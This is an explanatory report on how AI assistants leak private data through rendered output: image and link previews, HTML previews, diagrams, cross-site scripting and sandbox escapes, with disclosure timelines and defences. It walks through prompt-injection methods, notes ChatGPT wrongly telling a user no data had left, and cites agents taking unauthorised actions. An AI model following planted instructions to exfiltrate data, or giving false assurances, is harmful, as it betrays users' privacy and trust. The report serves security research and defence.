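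If a click counts as a human decision only when the person could see its effect and refuse it, the click was a weak safeguard in Slack and hardly a safeguard at all in Microsoft 365 Copilot. After Rehberger reported a similar leak in Amazon Q for Business, Amazon stopped displaying links in the assistant's answers, so users no longer had to decide whether to click.

### Link previews

A link preview takes away the user's choice about whether to send a request, even when the link's address is fully visible. Without a preview, the user can read the address, wonder why the assistant offered it, or ignore it before anything is sent. With a preview, the app sends the request before the user can do any of this, so not clicking avoids whatever is on the page but does not undo the leak.

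Messaging companies designed previews for links that people send to each other. People usually choose the links they post, and the addresses seldom contain anything they meant to keep private. An AI agent, however, may post a link on a stranger's instructions, and the preview loads before the reader has seen the message or chosen to open the link.

Rehberger explained the risk for Slack in August 2024. Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* quotes Slack's documentation, which says that Slack previews, or "unfurls", all links in messages from users and apps by default. When Rehberger posted a test link, the request came from a program called Slackbot and not from the user's browser, where a Content Security Policy could have blocked it.

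In February 2026, PromptArmor found the same problem with agents that people talk to through messaging apps. OpenClaw, a popular agent, was exposed by default when users connected it to Telegram. Users could turn link previews off with one line in OpenClaw's settings, which stopped the test data from arriving. Rehberger had described Slack's similar opt-out for apps about eighteen months earlier, but OpenClaw's developers had not turned previews off by default.

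PromptArmor also opened a website where people could test their own combination of agent and messaging app. The site records any preview request it receives, along with the data in the address, and visitors can report which agent was responsible. Apostol's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* lists Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio (Microsoft's tool for building agents), Slack and Discord among the affected platforms. The results show that these combinations can leak data, but not which is the most dangerous. Volunteers chose what to test and labelled their own results, so a popular combination would appear often even if most of its users had safe settings.

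PromptArmor asked messaging companies to offer a preview setting for individual chats, and agent developers to use whatever settings exist. The problem remains if the messaging app provides no setting or the agent's developer leaves it unchanged.

### How companies responded

Companies' first answers to these reports ranged from prompt acceptance to rejection.

| Product | Report sent | Initial decision | Change | Source |
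|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 8 April 2023 | Accepted | Fix announced to the finder on 15 June 2023 | Embrace The Red |
| ChatGPT | 9 April 2023 | "Won't fix" | Partial fix in December 2023, on the website only | Embrace The Red |
| GitHub Copilot Chat | 25 February 2024 | Accepted on 6 March | Fixed by June 2024 | Embrace The Red |
| Slack AI | 14 August 2024 | Evidence "insufficient" on 19 August | Patched on 20 August 2024 | PromptArmor |
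| OpenAI log viewer | 17 November 2025 | "Not applicable" on 4 December | Reopened on 22 January 2026, with a fix under way | PromptArmor |

The first two rows come closest to a controlled comparison, because Rehberger reported the same flaw to Microsoft and OpenAI a day apart. Microsoft took 68 days to fix it, while OpenAI took more than eight months to fix part of it. Rehberger recalls that OpenAI had no programme for rewarding such reports in early 2023, so he had to use email. He sent OpenAI another report in September and received only an automated reply. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has fixed a potentially serious ChatGPT flaw* reports that OpenAI released its check after he published the details.

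The changes in the last two rows also came after publication. Slack issued its patch on the day PromptArmor's post appeared. OpenAI confirmed the log viewer flaw after seeing PromptArmor's article, and said its staff had not seen the original report because Bugcrowd, an outside company that screens such reports, had handled it. These cases suggest that publicity can speed up a fix, but they probably make it seem necessary more often than it is, because researchers have more reason to publish early when a company has rejected their report.

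Some rejections reflected confusion about what the flaw was. PromptArmor was concerned that text in a public Slack channel could direct the assistant to send out data from a private one. Slack replied that any member of a workspace may read its public channels, which was true but did not address this concern. Data can leak this way even when the access rules work correctly at each step. PromptArmor acknowledged that people who screen reports find it hard to fit prompt injection into their existing categories.

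Other companies saw the behaviour as acceptable or already knew about it. In 2024, xAI closed all of Rehberger's reports about its chatbot Grok as "Informational". In November 2025, Google told a researcher that image leaks in Antigravity, its new programming tool, were "intended behavior". But according to Willison, Google publicly listed data exfiltration among the tool's known issues and said it was working to fix them. A rejected report therefore does not show that a product is safe, or even that the company thinks it is.

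### Demonstrations and known thefts

These disclosures show that the products would send out private data under the right conditions, but none documents a theft from an unwitting user. Samoilenko built a test site and asked readers to try the attack only on their own chats. Rehberger's live victim had consented, and PromptArmor's bank tool was a mock-up.

Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools for such attacks on AI agents. These tools might not use images or links in an answer, because agents can also leak data by browsing the web or calling other tools. Their development is a reason to expect attempts, but it does not confirm that anyone has stolen data through the products above.

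The lack of known thefts is weak evidence that none happened, because the clearest record of a successful attack is in the attacker's log. The company may have a copy of the model's output that contains the attacker's address, but somebody has to search for it. When OpenAI introduced its central check in 2023, Rehberger pointed out that the company could now monitor the requests for signs of an attack.

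Slack (2024) stated a day after its patch that it had "no evidence at this time" of unauthorised access to customer data. In its brief statement, Slack mentioned an investigation but did not describe the search. The finding would be much more reassuring if Slack had searched old answers for suspicious links than if it had only checked for complaints. Rehberger has since warned, in a passage Willison quoted in December 2025, that organisations mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

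The number of disclosures is a poor measure of how often criminals exploit these flaws, since it depends heavily on how hard researchers look. One person found the flaws in all eleven products covered in *Trust No AI*. In August 2025, the same person published about one report a day on flaws in AI tools, under the title "The Month of AI Bugs", so disclosures would rise sharply that month even if criminals had done nothing new.

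Disclosures also leave out flaws that companies find themselves. GitHub told Rehberger that it was already tracking the Copilot Chat flaw internally, and Anthropic gave a similar answer in 2026 to a researcher who found a leak in Claude's tool for fetching web pages. Without the outside reports, the public might not have learned of either flaw.

Counting every entry in an incident database as a theft would overstate the harm, because some entries describe only flaws that attackers could have used. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. The title of one of its 2024 entries, *Slack AI Vulnerability Exposes Private Channel Data*, could suggest that outsiders had read private messages. The entry's AI-generated summary says only that attackers could have done so and that Slack had patched the flaw.

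A simple formula shows which figure is missing. Let *N* be the number of conversations in a vulnerable product, *p* the share in which the model reads hostile content, and *q* the share of those in which data reaches the attacker. The expected number of leaks is then

*L* = *N* × *p* × *q*

Researchers approximately measure *q* when they run an attack repeatedly, as PromptArmor did in five trials. A company can count *N* from its own records. The disclosures don't estimate *p*, which depends on how much hostile text criminals have planted and how often people's assistants read it. If every attack worked, a product with a billion conversations would have about one leak at a *p* of one in a billion and about a thousand at a *p* of one in a million.

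## HTML, diagrams and scripts displayed inside the chat

The images and links in the attacks described so far could carry only what a model had written into their addresses. Many chat products now run small programs that the model writes, so a user can try a calculator, a game or an interactive chart without leaving the conversation. Unlike an image, a program can read the page it runs in, send many requests, respond to what the user types and open new windows.

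An attacker can use an image to steal only data from the model's context, but a script that runs with the website's own permissions can also fetch data outside that context, such as the user's other conversations. The script can keep running for as long as the page is open, so its effects may depend on what happens after the model has finished writing.

### What each format can reach

In a web page, HTML describes the content, CSS sets its appearance, and JavaScript, a programming language, lets the page respond to its user. A script here means a piece of JavaScript. Interfaces differ in how much of each language they accept from a model.

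| Output | What the interface takes in | What it could reach without restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Image | One web address | The host in the address, once |
| Diagram | A short description in a diagram language | The hosts of any images or links in the diagram, and the chat page itself if the labels can contain code |
| Page preview | HTML, CSS and JavaScript | Any host, any number of times, as well as new windows and the surrounding page |
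| Interactive canvas | The same languages, in a panel where the user and the model keep editing | The same as a preview, plus any services that the product connects to the canvas |

Previews and canvases overlap in practice. In February 2026, ChatGPT gained a preview that turns a block of HTML in an answer into a small working page. Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, says it looks like the latest version of a feature that OpenAI used to call Canvas.

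### Diagram languages

A diagram language lets a writer describe a drawing in a few lines of text. In Mermaid, a widely used one, `A --> B` produces two boxes joined by an arrow. Language models write these descriptions easily, and many interfaces automatically turn them into drawings.

Some diagram languages accept links, outside images or HTML in the labels, even though the description looks like harmless data. A product that blocks outside images in ordinary markdown may still load them through a diagram, unless its developers apply the same rule to both. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, had this gap in 2025. Rehberger reported that its chat loaded outside images in Mermaid diagrams, so planted text could make the agent send out private data. Cursor's developers fixed the flaw in version 1.3.

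Developers can choose between security levels in Mermaid. The default level displays HTML tags in labels as plain text and disables clicking, while another draws the whole diagram inside a sandbox. The same diagram description can therefore be safer in one product than in another.

Coding agents often rely on a different safeguard, asking for the user's approval. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that asks before it runs a command to delete files. If the agent has to ask only before using commands and other tools, it can display a diagram in its answer without approval, even when displaying the diagram contacts another computer.

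Lee and colleagues examined eight widely used coding agents by intercepting their messages to the model and studying their code. They withheld the agents' names because the developers were still handling the reports. A stranger's text could reach the model in all eight, although some routes required the user to approve a step first. The researchers found 15 security issues that they could combine to act without any approval, sending data from the user's machine in four agents and running commands of their choice in five. The results show that an approval system can leave gaps even in products that depend on it, but the totals cover many kinds of weakness and do not show how much display contributed.

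### Cross-site scripting through a model's answer

Browsers normally prevent a script on one site from reading the pages of another, so people can safely open a stranger's blog while logged in to their bank. But within its own site, a script can read the page and send requests that normally carry the user's login.

Cross-site scripting (XSS) is a flaw that lets an outsider's script run as if it were the site's own. The textbook example is a forum that inserts visitors' comments into its pages without checking them. If a comment contains a script, every later reader's browser runs it with the forum's permissions, because the browser cannot distinguish the parts of the page that the forum's owner wrote from the rest.

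Developers have two standard ways to stop scripts from running in the chat. They can convert the characters that have a special meaning in HTML into ordinary text, so the browser displays the script instead of running it. Or they can allow only a short list of harmless formatting and delete everything else.

A model's answer becomes a source of cross-site scripting when developers treat it as the company's own text. The model may have copied a script from a stranger's web page, or written one because the page contained an instruction to do so. Developers can easily overlook this because the company's own model wrote the answer. Markdown adds to the risk because MacFarlane's specification allows raw HTML, and a converter that follows it passes the HTML through to the chat page unless the developer turns this off.

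An AI system's answer needs the same treatment as a forum comment. The standard remedies, which stop code from running, work for most answers. A preview has to run its code, so developers put it in a sandbox instead.

### How a sandbox contains displayed code

Browsers let a site place one web page inside another, in a frame. If the site marks the frame as sandboxed, the browser withholds permissions such as running scripts, submitting forms and opening pop-up windows, and the site can restore them individually. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) explains that ChatGPT lets the preview run scripts but loads it from a separate web address. The browser then treats the preview as a different website, so its code cannot read the ChatGPT page around it.

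A chat product's sandbox has to keep displayed code from reading the surrounding page or sending data out. The browser's sandbox is much better at preventing the first. A sandboxed page can normally still load an image from any host, and it may hold private data even if it cannot read anything around it, because the model can write details from its context into the code. The product therefore needs further rules about what data the code may send out.

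According to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, ChatGPT's preview displayed content in a sandbox that kept it away from ChatGPT's cookies, the small records that keep a user logged in. When the content tried to contact an outside site, ChatGPT asked the user to approve the request.

Browsers also provide a messaging channel that lets frames exchange information with the page around them. Goyal compares it to a mail slot, because the preview can send messages to the main page but cannot enter it. The channel is safe only if the receiving page checks who sent each message.

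In autumn 2026, two security companies disclosed flaws in ChatGPT's preview. One flaw let data leave the sandbox, and the other let code enter the logged-in page.

| | Check Point's flaw | Parameter Labs' flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary that failed | The limits on what a preview could open and contact | The separation between the preview and the main ChatGPT page |
| What was at risk | Chat history, and passwords or computers if a fake window deceived the user | Private conversations and control of the account |
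| Least the victim had to do | Talk to a hostile custom GPT in the desktop app | Open a shared link while logged in |
| Fixed | 18 September 2026 | 26 October 2026 |
| Disclosed | 5 November 2026 | 28 October 2026 |

### A way out despite Lockdown Mode

Check Point's researchers found that the sandbox's permissions let a preview open pop-up windows that ran without the sandbox's restrictions. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that ChatGPT intercepted direct attempts to open a window, but the researchers could avoid this check. The window also escaped Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits outside connections more strictly but leaves users with fewer features, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*.

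The most serious case involved ChatGPT Classic, a desktop app in which such a window could open without a click. *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup* (Duggan, 2026) summarises Check Point's demonstrations. In one, a custom GPT, which is a version of ChatGPT that a user configures and can share, could send out the whole chat history while the victim was talking to it. The other demonstrations relied on deception. A pop-up could show ChatGPT's icon and offer a fake update, or the attacker could sign the user out and display a login page that collected the password.

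OpenAI removed the pop-up permissions from the preview's outer frame, and Check Point confirmed that its method no longer worked. Removing the permissions is a stronger protection than improving the old check would have been, because the browser enforces permissions whatever the displayed code does. The old check was part of the page that ran the untrusted code, so that code could have bypassed it.

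Lockdown Mode already blocked network requests from Canvas code, but opening a new window is another way to contact a host. A setting that blocks known routes one at a time has to cover every feature that can reach the network, including those that developers add for convenience. Eli Smadja, Check Point's head of research, told The Hacker News that AI security controls "are only as strong as the wider application environment around them".

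Duggan found no mention in Check Point's report of anyone exploiting the flaw. The report does not give the date when OpenAI set the permissions, so the flaw could have existed for up to seven months. The flaw was separate from the leak in Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel in the Code* (2026), which came from the isolated system where ChatGPT runs code, not from the display. Duggan also mentions flaws that another firm found in the browsers embedded in five AI developer tools, and attributes both cases to developers trusting an embedded browser more than they should.

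### A way into the logged-in page

In Parameter Labs' attack, the attacker published an ordinary ChatGPT conversation through the sharing feature. When a logged-in user opened the link, the attacker's code could run as part of the ChatGPT website. This was cross-site scripting, delivered through a shared conversation instead of a forum comment.

The preview's own sandbox held. Goyal traces the failure to ChatGPT's interactive graph component, which ran in the trusted main page. The component accepted a message from the preview without checking the sender and inserted the contents into the page as HTML. The two features are unrelated, and each looked harmless on its own. A security review of only the preview could easily have missed the faulty component.

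ChatGPT's Content Security Policy hindered the researchers but did not stop them, because it allowed scripts from an outside site that they could use. The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026) points out that blocking that site would not have fixed the underlying problem, since the preview could still have pushed HTML into the main page.

In a test between separate accounts, the code listed the victim's recent conversations, opened a private one that the victim had never shared, and sent a small part of it to the researchers' server. This text did not have to be in the context of the conversation that carried the attack. Goyal concluded that the code could take essentially any action on the victim's account. Parameter reported no use of the flaw against real users.

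The attack required less effort from the victim as the researchers refined it. Their first version worked only if the victim connected or used an app that the researchers controlled. The most reliable version of the shared link needed one click on the Preview button, and a later version opened the preview automatically. Goyal's team reproduced the automatic version three times in a separate account. This shows that it worked, but it is little evidence of how often it would have failed on other people's computers.

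OpenAI fixed the flaw eight days after Parameter reported it and raised its rating to P1, the company's most serious category. It paid the researchers $5,000, which Willison thought was "a bit cheap". OpenAI had been much slower to deal with the 2023 image leak, probably partly because it was a different type of flaw. People who screen security reports have dealt with cross-site scripting for decades and can see at once why a stranger's code in a logged-in session is dangerous.

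Check Point told The Hacker News that the two flaws were different vulnerabilities in the same component. OpenAI had fixed the first a month before Parameter reported the second, so removing the pop-up permissions did not close the route through the main page.

The victim's model took no part in the account takeover, so training that model better would not have prevented it. The assistant in the attacker's conversation wrote the preview, and could have stopped this version of the attack by refusing. But to recognise the danger from the code, it would have needed to know how another part of ChatGPT's page handled messages.

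### Fake pages at a genuine address

Even a perfect sandbox does not stop displayed content from deceiving the reader. Criminals exploited this in 2026, in a campaign that Push Security disclosed on 29 May under the name LLMShare. eWeek's *ChatGPT Share Links Abused Through Real OpenAI URLs* describes how they used advertising and a real shared page on ChatGPT's website. The page showed a false notice about high traffic and urged visitors to download an app, then redirected them to a site the attackers controlled.

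*Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected* (2026), a warning from Azerbaijan's government cybersecurity team, appears to describe the same campaign. According to the warning, the attackers wrote the notice in HTML and CSS and published it through ChatGPT's sharing feature. They did not have to break into OpenAI or run a script outside the sandbox. The familiar address made the notice convincing, and it could also get the page past security filters that judge a link by its website's reputation.

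Visitors chose to download the app, but the notice hid what they were downloading, much as link text can hide a link's address. Removing scripts from shared pages would not have helped, since the notice needed only text and styling. A clear label saying that another user made the page might help more, as long as ChatGPT displays it outside the area that the user controls. Otherwise the attacker could cover it or add a false one.

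## What models know about how their output will be displayed

A model could prevent some of these leaks by keeping private details out of the addresses it writes. To do that reliably, it has to know that displaying an image contacts the image's host and that its interface displays images. It also has to apply both facts while doing another task, such as summarising a web page. "Know" here means only that the model's output reliably reflects a fact.

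A model trained on text from the web has probably read many times that displaying an image sends a request to the image's address, because web manuals and articles about tracking pixels explain it. This is true in every product, but whether images in the model's output are displayed varies from product to product. A model that knows both facts can still fail to apply them when it writes. It might explain tracking pixels correctly to a user who asks about them, and then put a private detail in an image address in its next answer.

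### Writing for an unseen screen

A model does not normally see how its answer is displayed. If the answer includes an image, the image may load, fail to load or appear as raw markup. Unlike a tool call, an image usually returns no result to the model, so the model's context is the same in each case unless the user mentions what appeared.

Developers may also use the same model for a website, a phone app, a bank's help page and a program whose output nobody reads. OpenAI's Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version states that when another company builds on a model through OpenAI's programming interface, the model cannot know whether there is a user separate from the developer, or how its output relates to what that user sees (OpenAI, 2025).

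Training cannot fully teach a model how its output will be displayed, because interfaces change after training ends. ChatGPT gained its HTML preview in February 2026, and the preview lost its pop-up permissions in September. Another application may also display the text later, as OpenAI's log viewer did.

A careful model can manage without exact knowledge of its interface. Suppose an image is worth *v* to the user, and sending the contents of its address to a stranger would do harm *h*. If the model estimates the chance of that happening as *p*, it should leave the image out when

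*p* × *h* > *v*

If the harm is 1,000 times the value, any chance *p* above one in a thousand is enough to rule out the image. A model with reasonable doubt therefore protects the user almost as well as one that is certain. But if the model takes *p* to be zero, the rule permits the image however great the harm would be.

### A false belief about the code environment

ChatGPT can run programs in a sandbox to analyse a user's data, and OpenAI designed this sandbox to block direct internet access. In March 2026, Check Point Research disclosed a hidden way to get data out of it. A prompt the user copied from a website, or the instructions in a custom GPT, could make the model send out summaries of later messages and text from uploaded files.

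In one demonstration, the researchers built a custom GPT that acted as a personal doctor. The user uploaded laboratory results that included the patient's name and described some symptoms. ChatGPT wrote a medical assessment, and the researchers' server received both the assessment and the patient's identity. Before a custom GPT sends anything to an outside service, ChatGPT normally shows the user the destination and the data and asks for approval, but this time it didn't. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not and that the file was only in a secure internal location.

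Check Point Research explains that the model assumed the sandbox could not send data out, so it did not recognise the transfer as something to resist or report to the user. This assumption set *p* to zero in the formula, so even an intention to protect private data would not have led the model to act. The assumption was understandable because it matched OpenAI's description of the sandbox.

ChatGPT's denial fits this explanation but does not prove it. The hostile instructions might have worked even on a model that knew about the route. Researchers could test this by repeating the attack with a warning that the sandbox might leak. If the model then refused, the false belief was probably why the original attack worked. Either way, a user cannot rely on a model's assurance that no data has left, because the model may be repeating an assumption about its surroundings.

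OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself and finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News reported no evidence of malicious use. A model can also be wrong about the interface that displays its answers. If it mistakes a chat page for a plain terminal, it has no reason to be careful about image addresses.

### Applying a rule while writing

*LatentMD* (Lee and Kang, 2026) provides evidence on the third requirement by testing whether models can anticipate how software will read their markdown. A line of three backticks (small slanted quotation marks) opens a block of code, and another closes it. The interface shows everything in between as source text.

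When a model puts a whole document inside a code block and the document contains code blocks of its own, the line that should close the first inner block can close the outer one instead. The rest of the document then ends up outside it. The model can prevent this by using more backticks for the outer block than for any block inside it, for example four around three. It has to choose this number before it has written the inner blocks.

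In one case, a user asked Claude Opus 4.5 for a slide presentation as a markdown file. The model wrote all of it, but a program that extracted the file from the answer recovered only about half of the slides. The answer still looked like a plausible presentation on screen.

The benchmark has 4,179 prompts. The prompts in its main part ask for documents about programming tasks, and they either require an outer block, forbid one or don't mention it. Nine models produced about 37,600 answers in total. In 38.0% of the valid answers in the main part, the content was correct but the boundaries of the blocks were broken. Content counted as correct if it had the right headings, programming language and number of examples. The checks did not cover whether the code worked.

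The 38.0% figure is an average over easy and difficult prompts. When the prompt required an outer block, 95.5% of answers had broken boundaries. When the prompt did not mention one, 36.9% of answers had correct content but broken boundaries, so the difficult prompts alone do not explain the average. The researchers collected 248 real requests for markdown documents from public chat logs. Sixteen models broke a boundary in only about 2% of their answers to these requests.

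Uncertainty about the interface explains little of the failure. Lee and Kang ran the answers through four programs that convert markdown, and the share of visibly damaged answers differed by at most 0.2 percentage points between programs. The rule is public and these programs apply it almost identically, so the models mainly failed to use it. The models had no such trouble with JSON, a data format whose opening and closing marks are different characters.

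Hints in the prompt helped only partly:

| Hint | Average fall in the failure rate |
|---|---|
| The outer line must be longer than the inner ones | 23 percentage points |
| One example of correct nesting | 8 percentage points |
| Use at least four backticks for the outer line | 31 percentage points, from 96% to 65% |

The most effective hint left little of the planning to the model. It would still fail if an inner line had four backticks. In a separate test, the prompt stated the length of the inner line, but eight of the nine models almost never chose a longer outer line. Some matched the inner length, which is one character too short.

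The three closed models among the nine date from 2024 and 2025. Lee and Kang also switched off reasoning, the step in which a model works through a problem before answering, though reasoning might have helped. They later tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. Depending on the model, 10.3% to 31.4% of answers had correct content but broken boundaries. The rates fell mainly because newer models seldom added an outer block unless the prompt required one. When the prompt did require one, six of the seven still failed in at least 96% of answers.

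Claude Sonnet 5 was the exception, with a failure rate of 35%. It chose a safe outer length in 86% of cases when the inner line had three backticks, but in only 6% when it had four. This looks more like a habit that works in the most common case than an ability to work out what the software will do.

Claude Opus 4.5 could apply the rule but rarely did without a hint. When the prompt required an outer block, it failed in 99.6% of answers, but adding one of the hints reduced this to 21.3%. GLM-4.7 still failed in 97.4% of answers with the hints.

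LatentMD makes it risky to assume that a model will apply what it knows about display while working on another task. It does not show how often data leaks, because a broken code block does not send data to anyone and LatentMD did not test private data in images or links.

### What developers tell their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec asked models to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones. Its examples included tool requests that contain sensitive user data, even if they only fetch a web page. In one worked case, a website invites the model to check a user's tax credit by visiting an address that contains the user's social security number and income. The model should look for a more legitimate source instead.

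An image in an answer can cause the same kind of web request, but a model that read the list narrowly could miss it because an image is not a tool request. In another example from the Spec, which is closer to rendering, a web page tells the model to include a certain link in its answer, and the model should leave the link out. OpenAI added that a more complex instruction of this type might get the model to leak user information.

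The same version also included a sensible rule that models should act as if side effects will really happen, even in what is probably a test or simulation, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. Under this rule, a model would assume that the interface will contact any host named in an image address. This assumption limits the model little, because it can still include pictures whose addresses contain nothing private.

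OpenAI recommended that developers tell the model about a tool's possible side effects, and gave the example of a user's own computer versus a disposable sandbox. OpenAI already used system messages, its own instructions in the context, to tell the model whether it was in a voice conversation. It could also use them to tell the model which images the interface loads.

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. An unfamiliar interface is such a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, under the new Spec, minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. But what a model can foresee depends on what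 it knows about its interface, so it still needs a description of that interface.

OpenAI's updated rulebook has a new subsection on context, which covers how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. This will not help much with display, since a user's intentions seldom reveal which hosts a chat page contacts. The update also dropped most of the rules on style, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). The 2025 rules had made markdown the default format, which amounted to a guess that the interface would render it.

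Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but objected that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach much about difficult cases. The tax example from 2025 has the same weakness, because the website openly asks for a social security number. A model would learn more from a case in which nothing looks like a request for data and only displaying the answer sends the data.

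Anthropic trains its Claude models with a constitution. The company says this document explains the context in which Claude operates and directly shapes Claude's behaviour, though the model's outputs may not always live up to it. A model can learn general principles about display from such a document, but not the current settings of every product that uses the model.

The system prompt, a product's standing instructions to the model, is better suited to such details because the developer can change it at any time. Lawfare quotes the published prompt of Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, which instructs it to omit bullet points, headers and bold text if the user asks for minimal formatting. This instruction covers the reader's preferences but not how the interface handles the output. Lawfare adds that other laboratories keep their prompts private, so outsiders cannot easily check what those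 companies tell their models about display.

It is safer for developers to describe in the prompt what the interface might contact than to assure the model that no data can get out. Wrongly telling the model that images will load makes it slightly too cautious, while wrongly telling it that they won't load recreates the false belief in the Check Point case.

### Testing what a model expects

Testing whether a model follows written guidance does not necessarily test whether it can predict what its output will do when displayed. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests for how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec. A model could pass a test of a rule about private data in web addresses by avoiding anything that looks suspicious, without being able to tell which parts of its answer would trigger a request to another computer.

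A direct test would give the model a draft answer and a description of an interface, and ask which hosts would receive a request and what data they would get. The tester would then display the answer in the real interface and compare the prediction with the network log. Changing only the interface would show whether the model adjusts its prediction, and leaving out the description would show what it assumes by default.

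The LatentMD test that stated the inner length resembles this design, because the model had the relevant fact and software checked the result. But LatentMD scored only what the model wrote and did not ask what it expected to happen. A test of rendering should measure both, because the two failures need different remedies. If a model predicts requests correctly only when it has a description of the interface, the developer can add one to the system prompt. If it predicts the request and writes the private detail into the address anyway, a better description is unlikely to help, and the developer has to change the training or the interface.

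## Training models to foresee and refuse harmful effects

Training could protect users by teaching a model to predict what its output will do and avoid harmful effects, or by teaching it to ignore strangers who ask for those effects. Almost all the published results for language models concern the second approach. They show that training can make attacks much less likely to succeed, but attackers who adapt or keep trying still get through, and few of the tests involve anything that an interface displays.

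### Penalties for side effects

Researchers first studied unwanted effects in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room. The robot will probably knock over any vase in its way, because the reward depends only on the box. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases but cannot list everything else in the room, so the paper suggests penalising changes to the environment in general.

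Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, express most proposals of this kind in one formula:

*r*<sub>total</sub> = *r* − λ × *d*(*x*, *b*)

Here *r* is the reward for the task and *x* is the state of the world after the agent acts. The baseline *b* is usually the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing, and *d* measures the difference between *x* and *b*. The number λ sets how much reward the agent should give up to avoid side effects. If λ is zero, the agent ignores them, and if λ is too large, the agent may refuse to act at all.

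Much of the research concerns the choice of *d*. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the situations that the agent can still bring about from *x* with those it could have brought about from *b*:

*d*(*x*, *b*) = average over all states *y* of max(reach(*b*, *y*) − reach(*x*, *y*), 0)

The function "reach" is higher when the agent can get from one state to another more easily. Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, and the penalty is larger for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one.

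Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, instead give the agent a set of extra goals and penalise any action that changes its ability to achieve them. They call this attainable utility preservation. For an action *a*, the penalty is

Σ |*Q*<sub>i</sub>(*x*, *a*) − *Q*<sub>i</sub>(*x*, ∅)|

where *Q*<sub>i</sub> is the most reward the agent could still collect for goal *i*, *x* is now the state before the action, and ∅ means doing nothing. In small grid puzzles, this discouraged an agent from pushing a crate into a corner where it would be stuck. The extra goals were random, and as few as five were enough.

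A silent image request can escape both measures. Suppose the agent's description of the world contains only the conversation and the user's files. When an answer loads an image from an outside host, the description does not record whether the host received the user's passport number, so the penalty does not count the leak, however large λ is. The agent also remains just as able to pursue its other goals.

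Relative reachability penalizes a system for making states of the world harder to reach. It would suit leaks of private data if the description of the world included what outsiders know, since nobody can make a stranger forget a passport number. Amodei and colleagues warned that such penalties depend heavily on how the designer describes the world. For example, a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing.

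"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" considers penalising an agent's influence, measured by how much information its actions can pass to its surroundings. The paper points out that this measure is flawed, because an agent would have maximum influence if somebody merely wrote down everything it did. The flaw is useful for web addresses, because a host's log records the addresses the agent requests. But the measure would also count the answer on the user's own screen, so the designer would still have to specify which readers matter.

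*Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, lists what a low-impact agent needs, including a model that can predict an action's effects. A chat model with a false belief about its interface lacks this. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) discusses leaving an AI system's messages out of the penalty for impact so that the system can say something useful. The penalty still blocks other routes for influence, but it does not make the messages safe. Similarly, restricting a chat model's tools does not make the URLs in its answers safe.

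Agents still often cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent did something unauthorised, such as contacting the wrong person. The rate was 38.8% for tasks with ambiguous requests and averaged 8.4% for the rest. It also varied by a factor of 4.7 between models that completed similar shares of their tasks, so a model's completion rate is a poor guide to how often it causes side effects.

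*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, uses the term "harmful success" for cases where an agent completes its task but also causes damage. It warns that the finished task may reassure users who would otherwise look for damage. A good summary can reassure users in the same way when an image in it leaks data.

### Ranking instructions by source

Much of the training against prompt injection teaches a model whose instructions to follow. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace and colleagues, 2024) compares a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. Operating systems solved this problem by giving programs different levels of access, and the paper proposes that models likewise follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict. A typical ranking puts the developer above the user, and both above text from web pages and tools.

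*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) summarises how Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5. They invented conflicts between three levels of instruction, then used example answers and human feedback to teach the model which level should take priority. The 2026 paper extends the hierarchy to five levels and makes the training penalty depend on how serious a violation is.

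Ranking works best when a hostile instruction comes from a low-ranked source. In Samoilenko's 2023 attack on ChatGPT, the user unknowingly pasted the hidden text into the chat, so it arrived as part of the user's own message. In the attacks through custom GPTs, the hostile instructions came from whoever configured the assistant. Ranking also does not teach the model what happens when an interface displays an image.

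### Training on simulated attacks

Developers can also show a model many attacks and train it to carry on with the user's task. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google DeepMind did this for Gemini 2.5. The researchers created conversations in which the model used tools and had private information in its context. Automated attackers then added hostile text to the data the tools retrieved.

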